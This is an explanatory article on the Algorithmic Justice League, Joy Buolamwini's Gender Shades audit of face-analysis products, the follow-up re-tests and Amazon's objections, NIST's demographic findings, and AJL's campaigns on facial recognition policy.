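# The Algorithmic Justice League: Joy Buolamwini's campaign against biased AI

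## What is the Algorithmic Justice League, and how does it reach the public?

The Algorithmic Justice League (AJL) is an American non-profit that documents and campaigns against the harm artificial intelligence does to people. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini founded it in 2016, while a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It became widely known two years later, when Buolamwini and fellow computer scientist Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. AJL has since campaigned against facial recognition in policing, housing, government services and airports. It also produces poems, films and workshops, which it regards as part of the same work as its research.

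### The white mask and the coded gaze

AJL began with a problem Buolamwini had while building the Aspire Mirror, a device that lays the image of an inspiring person over the user's reflection. The device relied on software to locate the user's face. According to AJL's *Our Mission*, the software had trouble detecting Buolamwini, who is Black, but not her lighter-skinned fellow students. When she drew a face on her palm, the software detected it immediately. It still missed her real face, so she finished the project wearing a white mask.

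A camera can miss a face because the room is dark or the lens is poor, but the same equipment picked up a few lines drawn on a palm, which suggests the software was at fault. One person's experience with one program can't show how often such programs fail, or for whom. Buolamwini needed to count the failures, which led to the audits.

Face-detection software generally learns from example photographs. If few of them show dark skin, the software will work poorly on dark faces, and developers who test it on similar photographs, or on one another, may never notice. Buolamwini uses the term "coded gaze" for the wider pattern in which technology reflects the priorities and prejudices of the people who build it, whether or not they intend harm. Her short film of the same name opened at the Museum of Fine Arts in Boston in 2016.

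From the start, Buolamwini meant the coded gaze to cover more than cameras. The MIT Media Lab's project description, *Algorithmic Justice League*, connects it with decisions about hiring, loans and time in prison. AJL's own examples include a widely used American healthcare algorithm that rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients. A fault of that kind may lie in what the designers chose to predict, and a more varied set of photographs would not fix it. The coded gaze is best read as a name for a range of failures that all stem from the builders' choices, rather than for a single mechanism.

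### Four face technologies

People tend to call any software that handles faces "facial recognition". AJL has published a primer on the different terms, and much of the later argument about its audits depends on the distinctions between them.

Face detection determines whether an image contains a face, and where. A phone camera does this when it draws a box around each face in a photo. Face analysis assigns attributes such as gender or age without identifying anyone. For example, a shop screen might guess a passer-by's age and sex to choose which advertisement to show.

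Facial recognition in the strict sense matches one face with another. Verification, or one-to-one matching, confirms a claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Identification, or one-to-many matching, searches a collection of faces to find out who someone is, as when a photo app suggests a friend's name or police try to match a blurry still from a shop camera.

The two forms of recognition carry very different risks, even with identical software. If a program wrongly matches two strangers once in every 100,000 comparisons, the danger is negligible for a phone lock, but searching a database of a million strangers will produce about ten false matches. AJL says the faces of more than 130 million American adults, or one in two, are in a facial recognition network. A false match led to the arrest of Robert Williams, a Michigan man, for a crime he had not committed.

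The white mask incident was a failure of face detection, and *Gender Shades* tested face analysis, so neither directly measures how well a police search works. A company whose software works poorly on dark skin in one task may well have the same problem in another, particularly if it trained both programs on similar pictures, but that inference needs testing.

### The organization in 2026

AJL is a project of Allied Media Projects, a Detroit non-profit that houses more than 120 media and technology projects, according to the grant list in the MacArthur Foundation's *Allied Media Projects*. In this arrangement, usually called fiscal sponsorship, an established charity receives grants on a project's behalf and is accountable for the money.

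There have been several sponsors. YarnLabs, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, held AJL's grants in 2019 and early 2020, as the MacArthur Foundation's *YarnLabs* record shows. The Ford Foundation was sending its money through the New Venture Fund by August 2020. Code for Science and Society then announced that it would sponsor AJL, and by 2023 it was receiving AJL's grants from Ford, from the Heising-Simons Foundation and from MacArthur, whose award appears in the MacArthur Foundation's *Code for Science and Society* record. These are the grants with published amounts:

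| Year | Funder | Amount | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Ford Foundation | $212,000 | YarnLabs |
| 2019 | MacArthur Foundation | $45,000 | YarnLabs |
| 2020 | Ford Foundation | $121,330 | YarnLabs |
| 2020 | MacArthur Foundation | $25,000 | YarnLabs |
| 2020 | Ford Foundation | $78,670 | New Venture Fund |
| 2021 | Ford Foundation | $570,000 | New Venture Fund |
| 2023 | Ford Foundation | $1,330,000 | Code for Science and Society |
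| 2023 | Heising-Simons Foundation | $400,000 | Code for Science and Society |
| 2023 | MacArthur Foundation | $250,000 | Code for Science and Society |
| 2025 | MacArthur Foundation | $250,000 | Allied Media Projects |
| 2025 | Ford Foundation | $710,144 | Allied Media Projects |
| 2026 | MacArthur Foundation | $500,000 | Allied Media Projects |

Adding up the column would be a mistake, because it may count some money twice. Ford's two 2020 grants total exactly $200,000, which suggests a single award that was transferred when AJL changed sponsors. Something similar may have happened in 2025, when a new Ford grant began ten months before the previous one was due to end. Ford is the largest funder on the list even if the 2025 grant repeats part of the earlier one. The list includes no technology companies, which matters because AJL audits them. AJL also thanks the Hewlett Foundation, without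 giving an amount, in its announcement of the *AJL Decade of Impact Masquerade*, a tenth-anniversary event it scheduled for November 14, 2026 in Boston.

AJL has a small staff. Buolamwini, its founder, is also its president, and the MIT Media Lab now lists her as a past member. Rebekah Tweed is managing director, Gail Leibowitz leads operations and Ana Karen manages communications. There are three senior advisers: Tawana Petty on policy, Sushma Raman on research and Jaleesa Trapp on education. Petty was previously AJL's director of policy and advocacy, the title listed in Democracy Now!'s *Tawana Petty*, and held that post in April 2023, when the Center for AI and Digital Policy gave her an award. Sasha Costanza-Chock, who wrote the book *Design Justice* and led AJL's research for some years, is now director of research emeritus. AJL's team page lists no current director of research or policy.

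MacArthur divides AJL's work into three areas. AJL tells stories about AI's effects, lobbies for rules that would prevent harm and provide redress, and runs a Harms Reporting Tool, where people describe what an AI system did to them and learn where they might get help. Buolamwini calls such people "the excoded". AJL also says it follows four principles: affirmative consent, meaningful transparency, continuous oversight and accountability, and "actionable critique", which it defines as ending harmful practices "rather than name and shame". The last principle is slightly at odds with AJL's history of publishing companies' error rates beside their names, though AJL can reply that it also turns its findings into recommendations.

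*Fast Company* named AJL one of the ten most innovative companies in artificial intelligence in 2021. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, gave its 2020 Pioneer Award to Buolamwini, Gebru and their fellow researcher Deborah Raji. *TIME* put Buolamwini on its 2023 list of the hundred most influential people in AI, and in 2024 she won the digital civil rights award of the NAACP, the American civil rights organization, and the Archewell Foundation. AJL also gives awards, and Williams received its first Gender Shades Justice Award. AJL (2025) announced that the first Global AI Justice Award, worth $5,000, went to Megan Garcia, who had sued the chatbot company Character.AI after the death of her son. Neither her case nor the award concerns faces, which suggests that AJL's interests have spread well beyond them.

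### Evocative audits

An algorithmic audit compares a system's results across groups of people, usually in a table. Buolamwini's 2022 MIT dissertation, *Facing the Coded Gaze with Evocative Audits and Algorithmic Audits*, pairs it with the evocative audit, a work of art or testimony that shows what a system's failure means to the person affected.

Buolamwini's best-known example, "AI, Ain't I A Woman?", predates the theory. It is a spoken poem with video that shows face-analysis tools mislabelling and misgendering famous Black women. *Dr Joy Buolamwini*, a profile from the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, names Oprah Winfrey, Serena Williams and Michelle Obama among the women whom "household tech platforms" misclassified. The title repeats a question traditionally attributed to Sojourner Truth, an abolitionist who had escaped slavery and spoke at a women's rights convention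 in Ohio in 1851. Truth objected that the prevailing idea of a woman excluded Black women, and Buolamwini makes the same objection about software.

The worst product in *Gender Shades* mislabelled about a third of the darker-skinned women. A reader can take in that figure and feel nothing, and must trust the researchers about who was in the photographs. People watching the poem, by contrast, already know who Michelle Obama is, so they can check the label against her face without needing a benchmark or a definition of error. Because the women are famous, a company could hardly claim that pictures of them were hard to find. Calling a Black woman a man also repeats an insult with a long and ugly history, which a percentage does not convey.

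The poem and the audit strengthen each other, but the poem relies more on the audit because it cannot show how often classifiers fail. An artist chooses the failures that make the point, and even an excellent classifier will get some celebrity wrong if given enough photographs. An engineer who saw only the video could reasonably dismiss it. The audit is harder to dismiss because it shows that the errors fall in a pattern.

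AJL applied the same method to sound in *Voicing Erasure*, released in March 2020. Several women and non-binary scholars, including the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw and the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, share the reading of Buolamwini's poem. The piece draws on a 2020 study, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, in which Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial systems and found that they transcribed Black speakers less accurately than white speakers. "Erasure" refers both to software garbling what Black speakers say and to the omission of women researchers, including Koenecke, from coverage in *The New York Times*, as described in AJL's *Our Library*. AJL later made the same complaint about an episode of the CBS programme *60 Minutes* on facial recognition, which omitted Buolamwini, Gebru and Raji. Both complaints may be fair, but a newspaper's omission is not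 evidence about speech software, and the poem's listeners have to make that distinction themselves.

AJL describes its Drag vs AI workshops as hands-on sessions on identity, gender presentation, face surveillance and algorithmic harm. Drag suits the subject because gender classifiers infer gender from how a face looks, and drag performers deliberately change how their faces look. The workshops therefore raise the question of whether software should assign gender from appearance at all, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

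### The film, the book and the opinion pages

Far more people have learned about AJL through the documentary *Coded Bias* than through any workshop. Shalini Kantayya's film premiered at the Sundance Film Festival in January 2020, with a $25,000 MacArthur grant to bring AJL's team there. It was later released on Netflix and nominated for an Emmy. The film follows Buolamwini from the white mask to the campaign for American legislation on AI, and shows other people harmed by AI systems. Kantayya argues that AI already threatens civil rights and that the law has not caught up. AJL publishes a viewing guide for people who host screenings that suggests what audiences can do next.

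For the film's fifth anniversary, Buolamwini took it on a year-long tour of six continents, which ended in March 2026. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Dr. Joy Buolamwini Concludes Global ‘Coded Bias’ World Tour* (2026) describes the participants as researchers, policymakers, artists and technologists. Many of them probably already agreed with her. Her TED talk on algorithmic bias has had more than 1.8 million views, and over 500 people registered for an online event about her book. These figures measure reach, but finding out whether any of this changed minds would require questioning viewers before and after, or comparing them with similar people who had not watched.

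Buolamwini's 2023 bestseller, *Unmasking AI: My Mission to Protect What Is Human in a World of Machines*, tells her story from eager student to public campaigner. It argues for more representative data, open auditing and laws with consequences for those who cause harm, and it also addresses the fear that AI might end humanity. By then her thinking had moved from repairing the software to asking whether anyone should use it. In PRINT Magazine's *Design Matters* (2026), an interview before a festival audience, she recalled that better data sets had once looked like the answer, but that "accurate systems can be abused", and that the question had become what kinds of technology a society wants.

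Buolamwini's shorter writing usually addresses a particular decision. When IBM withdrew from facial recognition in June 2020, AJL praised the company and pressed others to follow, and in an open letter it called for a fight against face surveillance to protect Black lives. In *The Atlantic*, she argued that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) should stop using facial recognition, and warned taxpayers about ID.me, the private company whose face checks the government was urging them to use. A companion piece on AJL's site, *AI and Taxes: We Deserve Better*, added that people who used ID.me gave up their right to join a class action against it. *Reining In A.I. in Law Enforcement*, aimed at officials, praised the limits that the White House budget office had proposed on federal agencies' use of AI, but warned that gaps in the guidance could still leave people exposed.

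Of these, the tax article was followed by the clearest change, when the IRS said in 2022 that it would move away from third-party facial recognition. Other groups were also pressing the agency at the time, so the article was at most partly responsible.

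## What did the audits find, and did the products improve?

To learn how often face software failed, and on whom, Buolamwini needed photographs of many people whose sex and skin colour were known. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that two standard collections consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people. They made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government collection, and 86.2% of Adience, a collection for testing software that guesses gender and age. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A and 7.4% of Adience, so a program could get every one of them wrong and still score above 92% on either collection.

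### How Gender Shades worked

Buolamwini and Gebru built their own collection, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB), from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. All six countries rank high for the share of women in parliament, and the African and Nordic populations lie near opposite ends of the range of human skin colour. Parliamentarians are also public figures, and researchers may freely use their portraits from government websites. The portraits are easy for software to analyse because people hold still, face the camera and have decent light, so Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on ordinary snapshots.

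Three people, including Buolamwini and Gebru, labelled each face, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, six skin types that dermatologists use to judge skin cancer risk. Skin type suited the purpose better than race, because racial categories differ between countries and each covers many shades. But the scale is coarse for dark skin, and judgments from photographs can easily be off by one type. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore merged types I to III into "lighter" and types IV to VI into "darker".

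"Gender Shades" classified people only as "male" or "female", because the products offered no other labels, and assigned these labels based on names, titles and appearance. The test therefore can't show how the products perform on transgender people or anyone whom neither label fits.

In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++. They then compared four intersectional subgroups. These are the shares of each group that the products mislabelled:

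| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

### IBM's errors, worked through

Darker women make up 21% of the faces in PPB but account for 61% of IBM's errors. A customer who saw only the last column would not know this and might think the product tolerable. PPB contains about 271 darker women, 318 darker men, 296 lighter women and 385 lighter men. Multiplying each group's size by its error rate gives about 94 errors on darker women, 38 on darker men, 21 on lighter women and 1 on lighter men, for a total of 154, or 12.1% of the 1,270 faces.

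Chance can't explain the gap between 34.7% and 0.3%. With 271 women in the group, random variation might move the 34.7% by about six percentage points in either direction. *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), addressed to a committee of the US House of Representatives, gave a finer breakdown in which the error rate for women with skin types associated with Blackness reached 47%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

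Comparing people by skin colour alone, or by sex alone, would also have missed much of the pattern. Face++ mislabelled 16.5% of darker faces and 4.7% of lighter ones, but only 0.7% of darker men, its lowest error rate for any of the four groups. In nearly all its errors, it labelled a woman as a man.

The arithmetic also shows that the paper swaps two terms. Buolamwini and Gebru derive their error rates from what they call the "positive predictive value" (PPV). Properly, the PPV for women is the share of faces labelled female that belong to women. But the error rates add up to IBM's 12.1% total only if they describe the share of each group that the software got wrong, so the row labelled "PPV" must hold the share it got right. The row labelled "true positive rate" (TPR) holds the real PPV, also known as precision. IBM's product correctly labelled about 452 women and wrongly labelled about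 39 men as women, so 92.1% of its "female" labels were right, which matches the paper's TPR for women. The mix-up doesn't change the finding that IBM's product labelled about a third of darker women as men.

Buolamwini and Gebru also checked whether poor photographs might have caused the errors. Nearly all the darker-skinned people in PPB sat in African parliaments, and most of the lighter-skinned people sat in European ones, whose portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform in pose. They therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were of comparable resolution and 91 of the 437 members had lighter skin. Among the South Africans, Microsoft's product mislabelled 23.8% of darker-skinned women and nobody else. Face++ mislabelled 36.0% of these women and IBM's product mislabelled 33.1%, while no other South African group had an error rate above 5.7%.

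This makes image quality an unlikely cause of the errors, although the South African portraits include only about 27 lighter women, too few to measure a low error rate precisely. The result also doesn't show that skin colour itself caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged that dark skin might be correlated with face shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were rare in the companies' training photographs.

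### Disclosure and the re-test

The Gender Shades team privately notified Microsoft, IBM and Megvii before publishing its results, much as security researchers usually warn a program's maker about a flaw and allow time for a repair. AJL's researchers later proposed a general practice of this kind, called "coordinated bias disclosure". On December 19, 2017, the team sent the three companies the paper with their names removed. It published the results with the names included on February 9, 2018, and *The New York Times* reported them the same day. Earlier audits had often kept vendors anonymous or tested just one. Because Gender Shades named three competitors together, a repair by one would put pressure on the other two.

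IBM was the first to release a new version, after 66 days, followed by Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190. IBM's chief research scientist, Ruchir Puri, told the Associated Press "I responded pretty much right away", as O'Brien (2019) reported in *Face recognition researcher fights Amazon over biased AI*.

For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini ran PPB through the three updated products in August 2018. They also tested Rekognition, which Amazon was selling to police, and the product made by Kairos, a small company that had responded publicly to Gender Shades. The table gives the error rates for darker women and the gap between each product's best and worst subgroups at the re-test.

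| Product | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, August 2018 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 16.7 points |
| Amazon | no test | 31.4% | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | no test | 22.5% | 22.5 points |

The three companies named in 2018 had improved most on darker women, without losing accuracy on other groups. Their overall error rates fell by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points. IBM's product still mislabelled one darker woman in six. Rekognition made no mistakes on lighter men, but on darker women it did about as badly as IBM's and Megvii's products had in 2017.

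All the August figures leave out faces that a product failed to detect, so those failures don't count as errors. Buolamwini had experienced this kind of failure herself, before she put on the white mask. The products may therefore have served darker-skinned people worse than the table shows.

There is some evidence that public naming contributed to the improvement, since IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates. But companies update face software regularly anyway, and nobody tested a comparable group of unnamed companies at both dates. Amazon and Kairos can't serve as that control group because they have no 2017 figures, so either might have started out worse and improved just as quickly.

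PPB had also become a known test. The researchers had not yet released the collection, but their paper named the six parliaments, and anyone could download the portraits. IBM ran its own replication. A company could have tuned its software to these faces, or to very similar ones, without improving as much on others. Even the large gains for darker women are weaker evidence than they look, because that group had by far the most room for improvement, while IBM could have cut its error rate on lighter men by at most 0.3 points. The audit probably hastened the repairs, given the timing and the companies' own announcements, but it is unclear by how much.

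### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the January 2019 results. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, called the paper misleading. Among other things, he complained that the researchers had used outdated software, since Amazon had made major improvements in November, after the test but before the results were published. Amazon had tested the new version on 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in how accurately it classified gender.

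The new version may well have been better, but the audit was a fair test of the old one, which had been on sale in August. In her reply, summarized in Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*, Buolamwini pointed out that some customers keep using older versions and asked how many had switched. She also objected that Amazon had disclosed too little about its test photographs for anyone to judge the result. Sorting people by ethnicity is a particular weakness here, because a sample of African Americans may contain few people with very dark skin.

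Wood also complained about confidence scores, which Rekognition attaches to each answer. Wood said the results looked much better at the level Amazon recommended. *Note to Press*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, made the same argument using IBM's replication, which found an error rate of 3.46% rather than 16.97%. ITIF mistakenly attributed the 16.97% figure to the first study, which found 34.7% for IBM. The 16.97% figure comes from the August 2018 re-test.

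IBM got its low figure by counting only answers in which the software was more than 99% confident. A program that skips the hard cases will make fewer mistakes, so a fair report must also include how many people it skipped and who they were. In 2017 IBM's software was least confident about darker-skinned women, so a strict threshold would probably have excluded more of them than of any other group, and made the product look fairer without improving its results for them.

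Buolamwini added that software can assign high confidence to a wrong answer, and that users often leave the default settings alone. One of Rekognition's few publicly known police customers, the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon, said it used the results only as leads, but told the website Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." That admission weakens the threshold defence, at least for this customer.

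Amazon's stronger objection was that gender classification is face analysis, while police use facial recognition. Wood said the two used completely different underlying technology and training data. ITIF agreed and added that police don't use software to determine the sex of people they encounter.

Buolamwini answered that police could use gender to narrow a search. In her testimony to Congress, she also cited an Intercept investigation into IBM's use of New York police footage to develop tools that search video by hair colour and skin tone. In a post quoted in WHYY's *Researchers say Amazon face-detection technology shows bias*, she argued that if one of a company's face products was biased, its others were unlikely to all be free of bias.

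A group of AI researchers backed her in an open letter that spring. Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition* counted 26 signatories, and Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition* later put the number at around 45. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division. Gebru also signed, so the group was not wholly independent of the original research.

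According to VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis*, the signatories argued that many specialists regard facial recognition and face analysis as closely related, and that developers can train face-analysis software on recognition data. They said bias in one was therefore "cause for concern in the other", and asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police while laws and safeguards were missing. Amazon announced a pause in police use more than a year later, in June 2020.

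Wood was right that the audit had not measured recognition, but the signatories had claimed only that it gave cause for concern. Amazon's published check of recognition was limited. Wood reported that Rekognition had compared parliamentary portraits with a million other faces and produced no false matches at the 99% threshold. A strict threshold reduces false matches in any system, but it also makes the system miss more true ones. Wood did not say how many true matches Rekognition had missed or break down the results by sex or skin type.

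### Does the bias extend to facial recognition?

The best evidence came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in December 2019. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from American mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

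The NIST team wrote that it had set out to measure "analogous effects" to those in two studies of how gender classification performed on Black women, almost certainly *Gender Shades* and *Actionable Auditing*. It also cited several recent studies of face recognition and a Georgetown University report on police use of the technology, so AJL's audits were one of several prompts for its work. Like Amazon, the team noted that neither gender study had evaluated face recognition, although people had widely cited both as evidence against it.

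But recognition had a similar problem. The largest differences were in false positives, where the software matches photographs of two different people. These rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. With the application photographs, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. With mugshots, they were highest for American Indians and also elevated for African Americans and Asians. Women had more false positives than men, though sex made less difference than race. False negatives, where the software fails to match two photographs of the same person, usually varied by a factor of less than three.

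The practical effect of a 100-fold difference in error rates depends on the lower rate. If software wrongly matches one in a million pairs of strangers from one group, it would wrongly match one in 10,000 from another. That difference matters far more when searching a database than when unlocking a phone.

Several algorithms from China had low false-positive rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that training photographs matter. The NIST team did not test this. Grother said "we do not explore what might cause these differentials" in a statement reproduced in infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition Software* (2019). Buolamwini's testimony describes a government-backed study of 11 commercial recognition systems in which the amount of light that skin reflects affected accuracy more than any other factor examined. The systems were slower and less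 accurate on darker skin.

NIST also found that some highly accurate one-to-many algorithms showed no detectable difference in false positives between groups. The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade body, cited an ITIF article that used the NIST data to argue that the best algorithms are "Neither Racist Nor Sexist". That is a reasonable description of a few products, but it doesn't help people whose local police use a different one. The NIST team advised owners to test their own algorithm on their own photographs. Amazon had said in January 2019 that Rekognition could not be downloaded for testing outside its cloud, so results for other companies' software don't establish how well Rekognition works.

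Police searches complicate the comparison further, because investigators often set no threshold. Every search then returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, for a person to review. According to Grother and colleagues, differences in the algorithm's false-positive rate no longer matter in that case, and the outcome depends on the reviewer. Chris Adzima of the Washington County Sheriff's Office told O'Brien that human review kept the computer's bias out of any action taken. But the NIST report cites evidence that people vary widely in their ability to match faces, that some do it poorly even without time pressure, and that their accuracy can depend on their own race and sex and those of the person pictured.

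NIST now publishes these comparisons in a regularly updated table, *FRTE Demographics*. For each one-to-one algorithm, NIST sets the threshold at which the software wrongly matches three in every 100,000 pairs of strangers overall. It then reports the lowest and highest rates across five regions, five age groups and two sexes, and the ratio between them. Buyers can therefore see whether a low average hides a much higher rate for one group, as Gender Shades found with IBM's 12.1% overall error rate.

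### Later audit work

AJL's later projects have dealt as much with how to run audits as with testing particular products. Gender Shades was a third-party audit, carried out by outsiders without a contract. AJL later audited Olay's Skin Advisor, which analyses customers' selfies, with the company's cooperation. Such cooperation can give auditors better access but also makes them more dependent on the company they are judging. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues (2022) catalogued 438 people and 189 organizations involved in auditing or related work, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten leaders in the field. They recommended mandatory independent audits against clear standards, disclosure of the main findings, notice to people whom an algorithm judges, and a role in audits for those it is most likely to harm. They also called for standard ways to report harm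 and for evaluation of the auditors themselves. AJL's CRASH project (Community Reporting of Algorithmic System Harms) studied whether "bug bounties", which pay outsiders for finding security flaws, could work for algorithmic harm. Such a scheme would need rules on what counts as a flaw, since a company may deny, as Amazon did, that an auditor has found one.

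## What have its campaigns against facial recognition achieved?

AJL first asked companies to restrain themselves. In December 2018, ten months after *Gender Shades*, it launched the Safe Face Pledge with Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology. Signatories promised to value human life, dignity and rights, address harmful bias, be open about their work, and build these commitments into their business practices.

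### The pledge and the moratorium

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, signed the pledge as a supporter. In *FLI signs Safe Face Pledge* (2018), it summarized the main promises as no lethal use, no lawless police use, and transparency in any government use. AJL's *Safe Face Pledge* also gave signatories six months to publish a statement explaining how they were complying.

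Simprints, Yoti and Robbie.AI signed the pledge at its launch, which Biometric Update covered in *Algorithmic Justice League calls on facial recognition companies to pledge ethics*. AJL had urged NEC, IBM, Microsoft, Google, Facebook, Amazon, Megvii and Axon to join, but none did, and AJL and Georgetown closed the project in February 2021. The pledge's requirements were most demanding for companies with police and military customers, so it appealed mainly to companies with little such business to lose.

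Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued in Stanford CIS's *Privacy groups urge tech firms to sign Safe Face Pledge* that if some companies refused to sell facial recognition software, others would step in. He said the public should regulate government agencies directly, since they answer to the public.

In May 2019, Buolamwini testified before the House oversight committee and called on Congress to halt police adoption of face technology "unless and until appropriate regulatory mechanisms are put in place". She also warned against a law that covered only facial recognition, since software that estimates skin type or age can help police profile people without identifying anyone.

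The committee's senior Republican, Jim Jordan, joined Democrats in calling for a pause, but Congress has never passed one. Democrats introduced a moratorium bill in 2020 and were still trying to pass one in September 2026, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026). The latest version would stop federal agencies from identifying people by face, voice or gait until Congress passed another law. It would affect local police only indirectly, by making some federal grants conditional on similar moratoriums. All the sponsors IANS listed are Democrats, so the bipartisan agreement of 2019 has not carried over to this bill.

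### Atlantic Plaza Towers and the city bans

Tenants in Brooklyn got a quicker result. In 2018 the landlord of Atlantic Plaza Towers, a rent-stabilized complex of more than 700 apartments, asked the state for permission to install facial recognition at the entrances. The tenants, most of them Black, organized against the plan, and in May 2019 more than 130 of them filed a formal objection through Brooklyn Legal Services. Buolamwini wrote in support of the tenants. The landlord dropped the plan that November.

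The tenants deserve most of the credit, since they had organized and found lawyers themselves. AJL's research gave them evidence that the system might fail on people like them. Because the landlord withdrew, the state never ruled on whether a landlord may require face scans. A bill introduced in July 2019 to keep the technology out of federally funded public housing did not pass. A 2021 New York City law requires tenants' consent before an entry system collects their data, but it does not ban facial recognition.

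San Francisco banned its own agencies from using facial recognition in May 2019. Boston's council voted unanimously to do the same in June 2020, after a campaign led by the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts and backed by AJL. Boston's police said they weren't using the technology at the time, so the ordinance blocked a future purchase rather than ending an existing practice.

By late 2021, close to 20 American cities had banned government use of facial recognition, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Some later backed down, including New Orleans, which loosened its ban in 2022. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that police officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. Boston's ban, still in force in 2025, forbids officials to request such searches but allows them to use evidence from a search that another agency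 ran on its own initiative.

### Why IBM, Amazon and Microsoft pulled back

IBM said on June 8, 2020, that it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of Rekognition on June 10, and Microsoft said the next day that it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it.

The audits can't explain the timing, because Amazon had known of its poor results since January 2019. Then, on May 25, 2020, a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd. Protests against police racism spread across the country and made selling surveillance tools to police look much worse.

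But the protesters were not mainly demonstrating about software, and companies could have responded in many other ways. Earlier campaigns had made giving up facial recognition an obvious choice. In 2018 the ACLU revealed that Amazon was selling its Rekognition software to police, then ran a test in which it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with mugshots. Amazon's own workers and shareholders objected too. AJL's audits, which covered products from all three companies, had provided perhaps the best-known evidence of racial bias.

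The ACLU of Massachusetts later credited the retreat to "ACLU and other activists' calls", which is partly fair, though campaigners have an interest in claiming victories. Amazon extended its pause in May 2021 without giving a reason (Common Dreams, 2021). Most plausibly, the protests forced the companies to decide, and several years of campaigning, including AJL's, determined what they decided. None of the three depended on police sales, so the concession cost them fairly little revenue.

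The companies' retreat from facial recognition has only partly held. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely, but the pause applies to police departments' criminal investigations, and in 2024 a Justice Department inventory listed an FBI project that used Amazon's Rekognition. IBM agreed in 2023 to work on a biometrics system for Britain's Home Office that includes face matching. Microsoft extended its restrictions in 2024, barring American police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. Police could still buy from specialists such as Clearview AI, much as Calo had predicted.

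### A federal office modelled on the FDA

In May 2020, AJL published *Facial Recognition Technologies in the Wild: A Call for a Federal Office*, by Erik Learned-Miller, Vicente Ordóñez, Jamie Morgenstern and Buolamwini. The paper proposes following a moratorium with a federal office modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices.

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. A bandage needs only basic controls, a powered wheelchair must meet further requirements, and a pacemaker generally needs approval, backed by clinical evidence, before anyone can sell it. The proposed office would likewise sort face technologies by the harm they could do and impose stricter controls on riskier ones. The FDA judges a device for a stated purpose, so under the same approach, the same matching software could be subject to much stricter rules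 for searching a police database than for unlocking a phone.

The main change under the FDA model would be that the maker of a high-risk product would have to show it was safe and effective for its intended use before selling it. IBM's classifier was already on sale when Buolamwini and Gebru discovered its faults.

An approval system has drawbacks. Medical regulators can weigh a drug's benefits and side effects for the same patient, but a police search may benefit the public while harming someone the software wrongly matches. Approval might also make uses that AJL would rather see refused seem respectable. Congress never created the office, so the system has not been tried.

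### The IRS and ID.me

In late 2021 the IRS announced that taxpayers would soon need an ID.me account to see their records online. To open one, most people had to upload an identity document and take a video selfie, which software compared with the photo on the document. ID.me's chief executive, Blake Hall, had said the company did only this one-to-one matching, but in January 2022 he acknowledged that it also compared new faces with a database to catch fraudsters with several accounts.

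Buolamwini's *Atlantic* article calling for an end to the IRS's face checks was part of a wider push. The digital-rights group Fight for the Future and other organizations ran their own campaign, and senators from both parties complained to the agency. On February 7, 2022, the IRS said it would move away from the face checks. Two weeks later it offered taxpayers a video interview with a person as an alternative.

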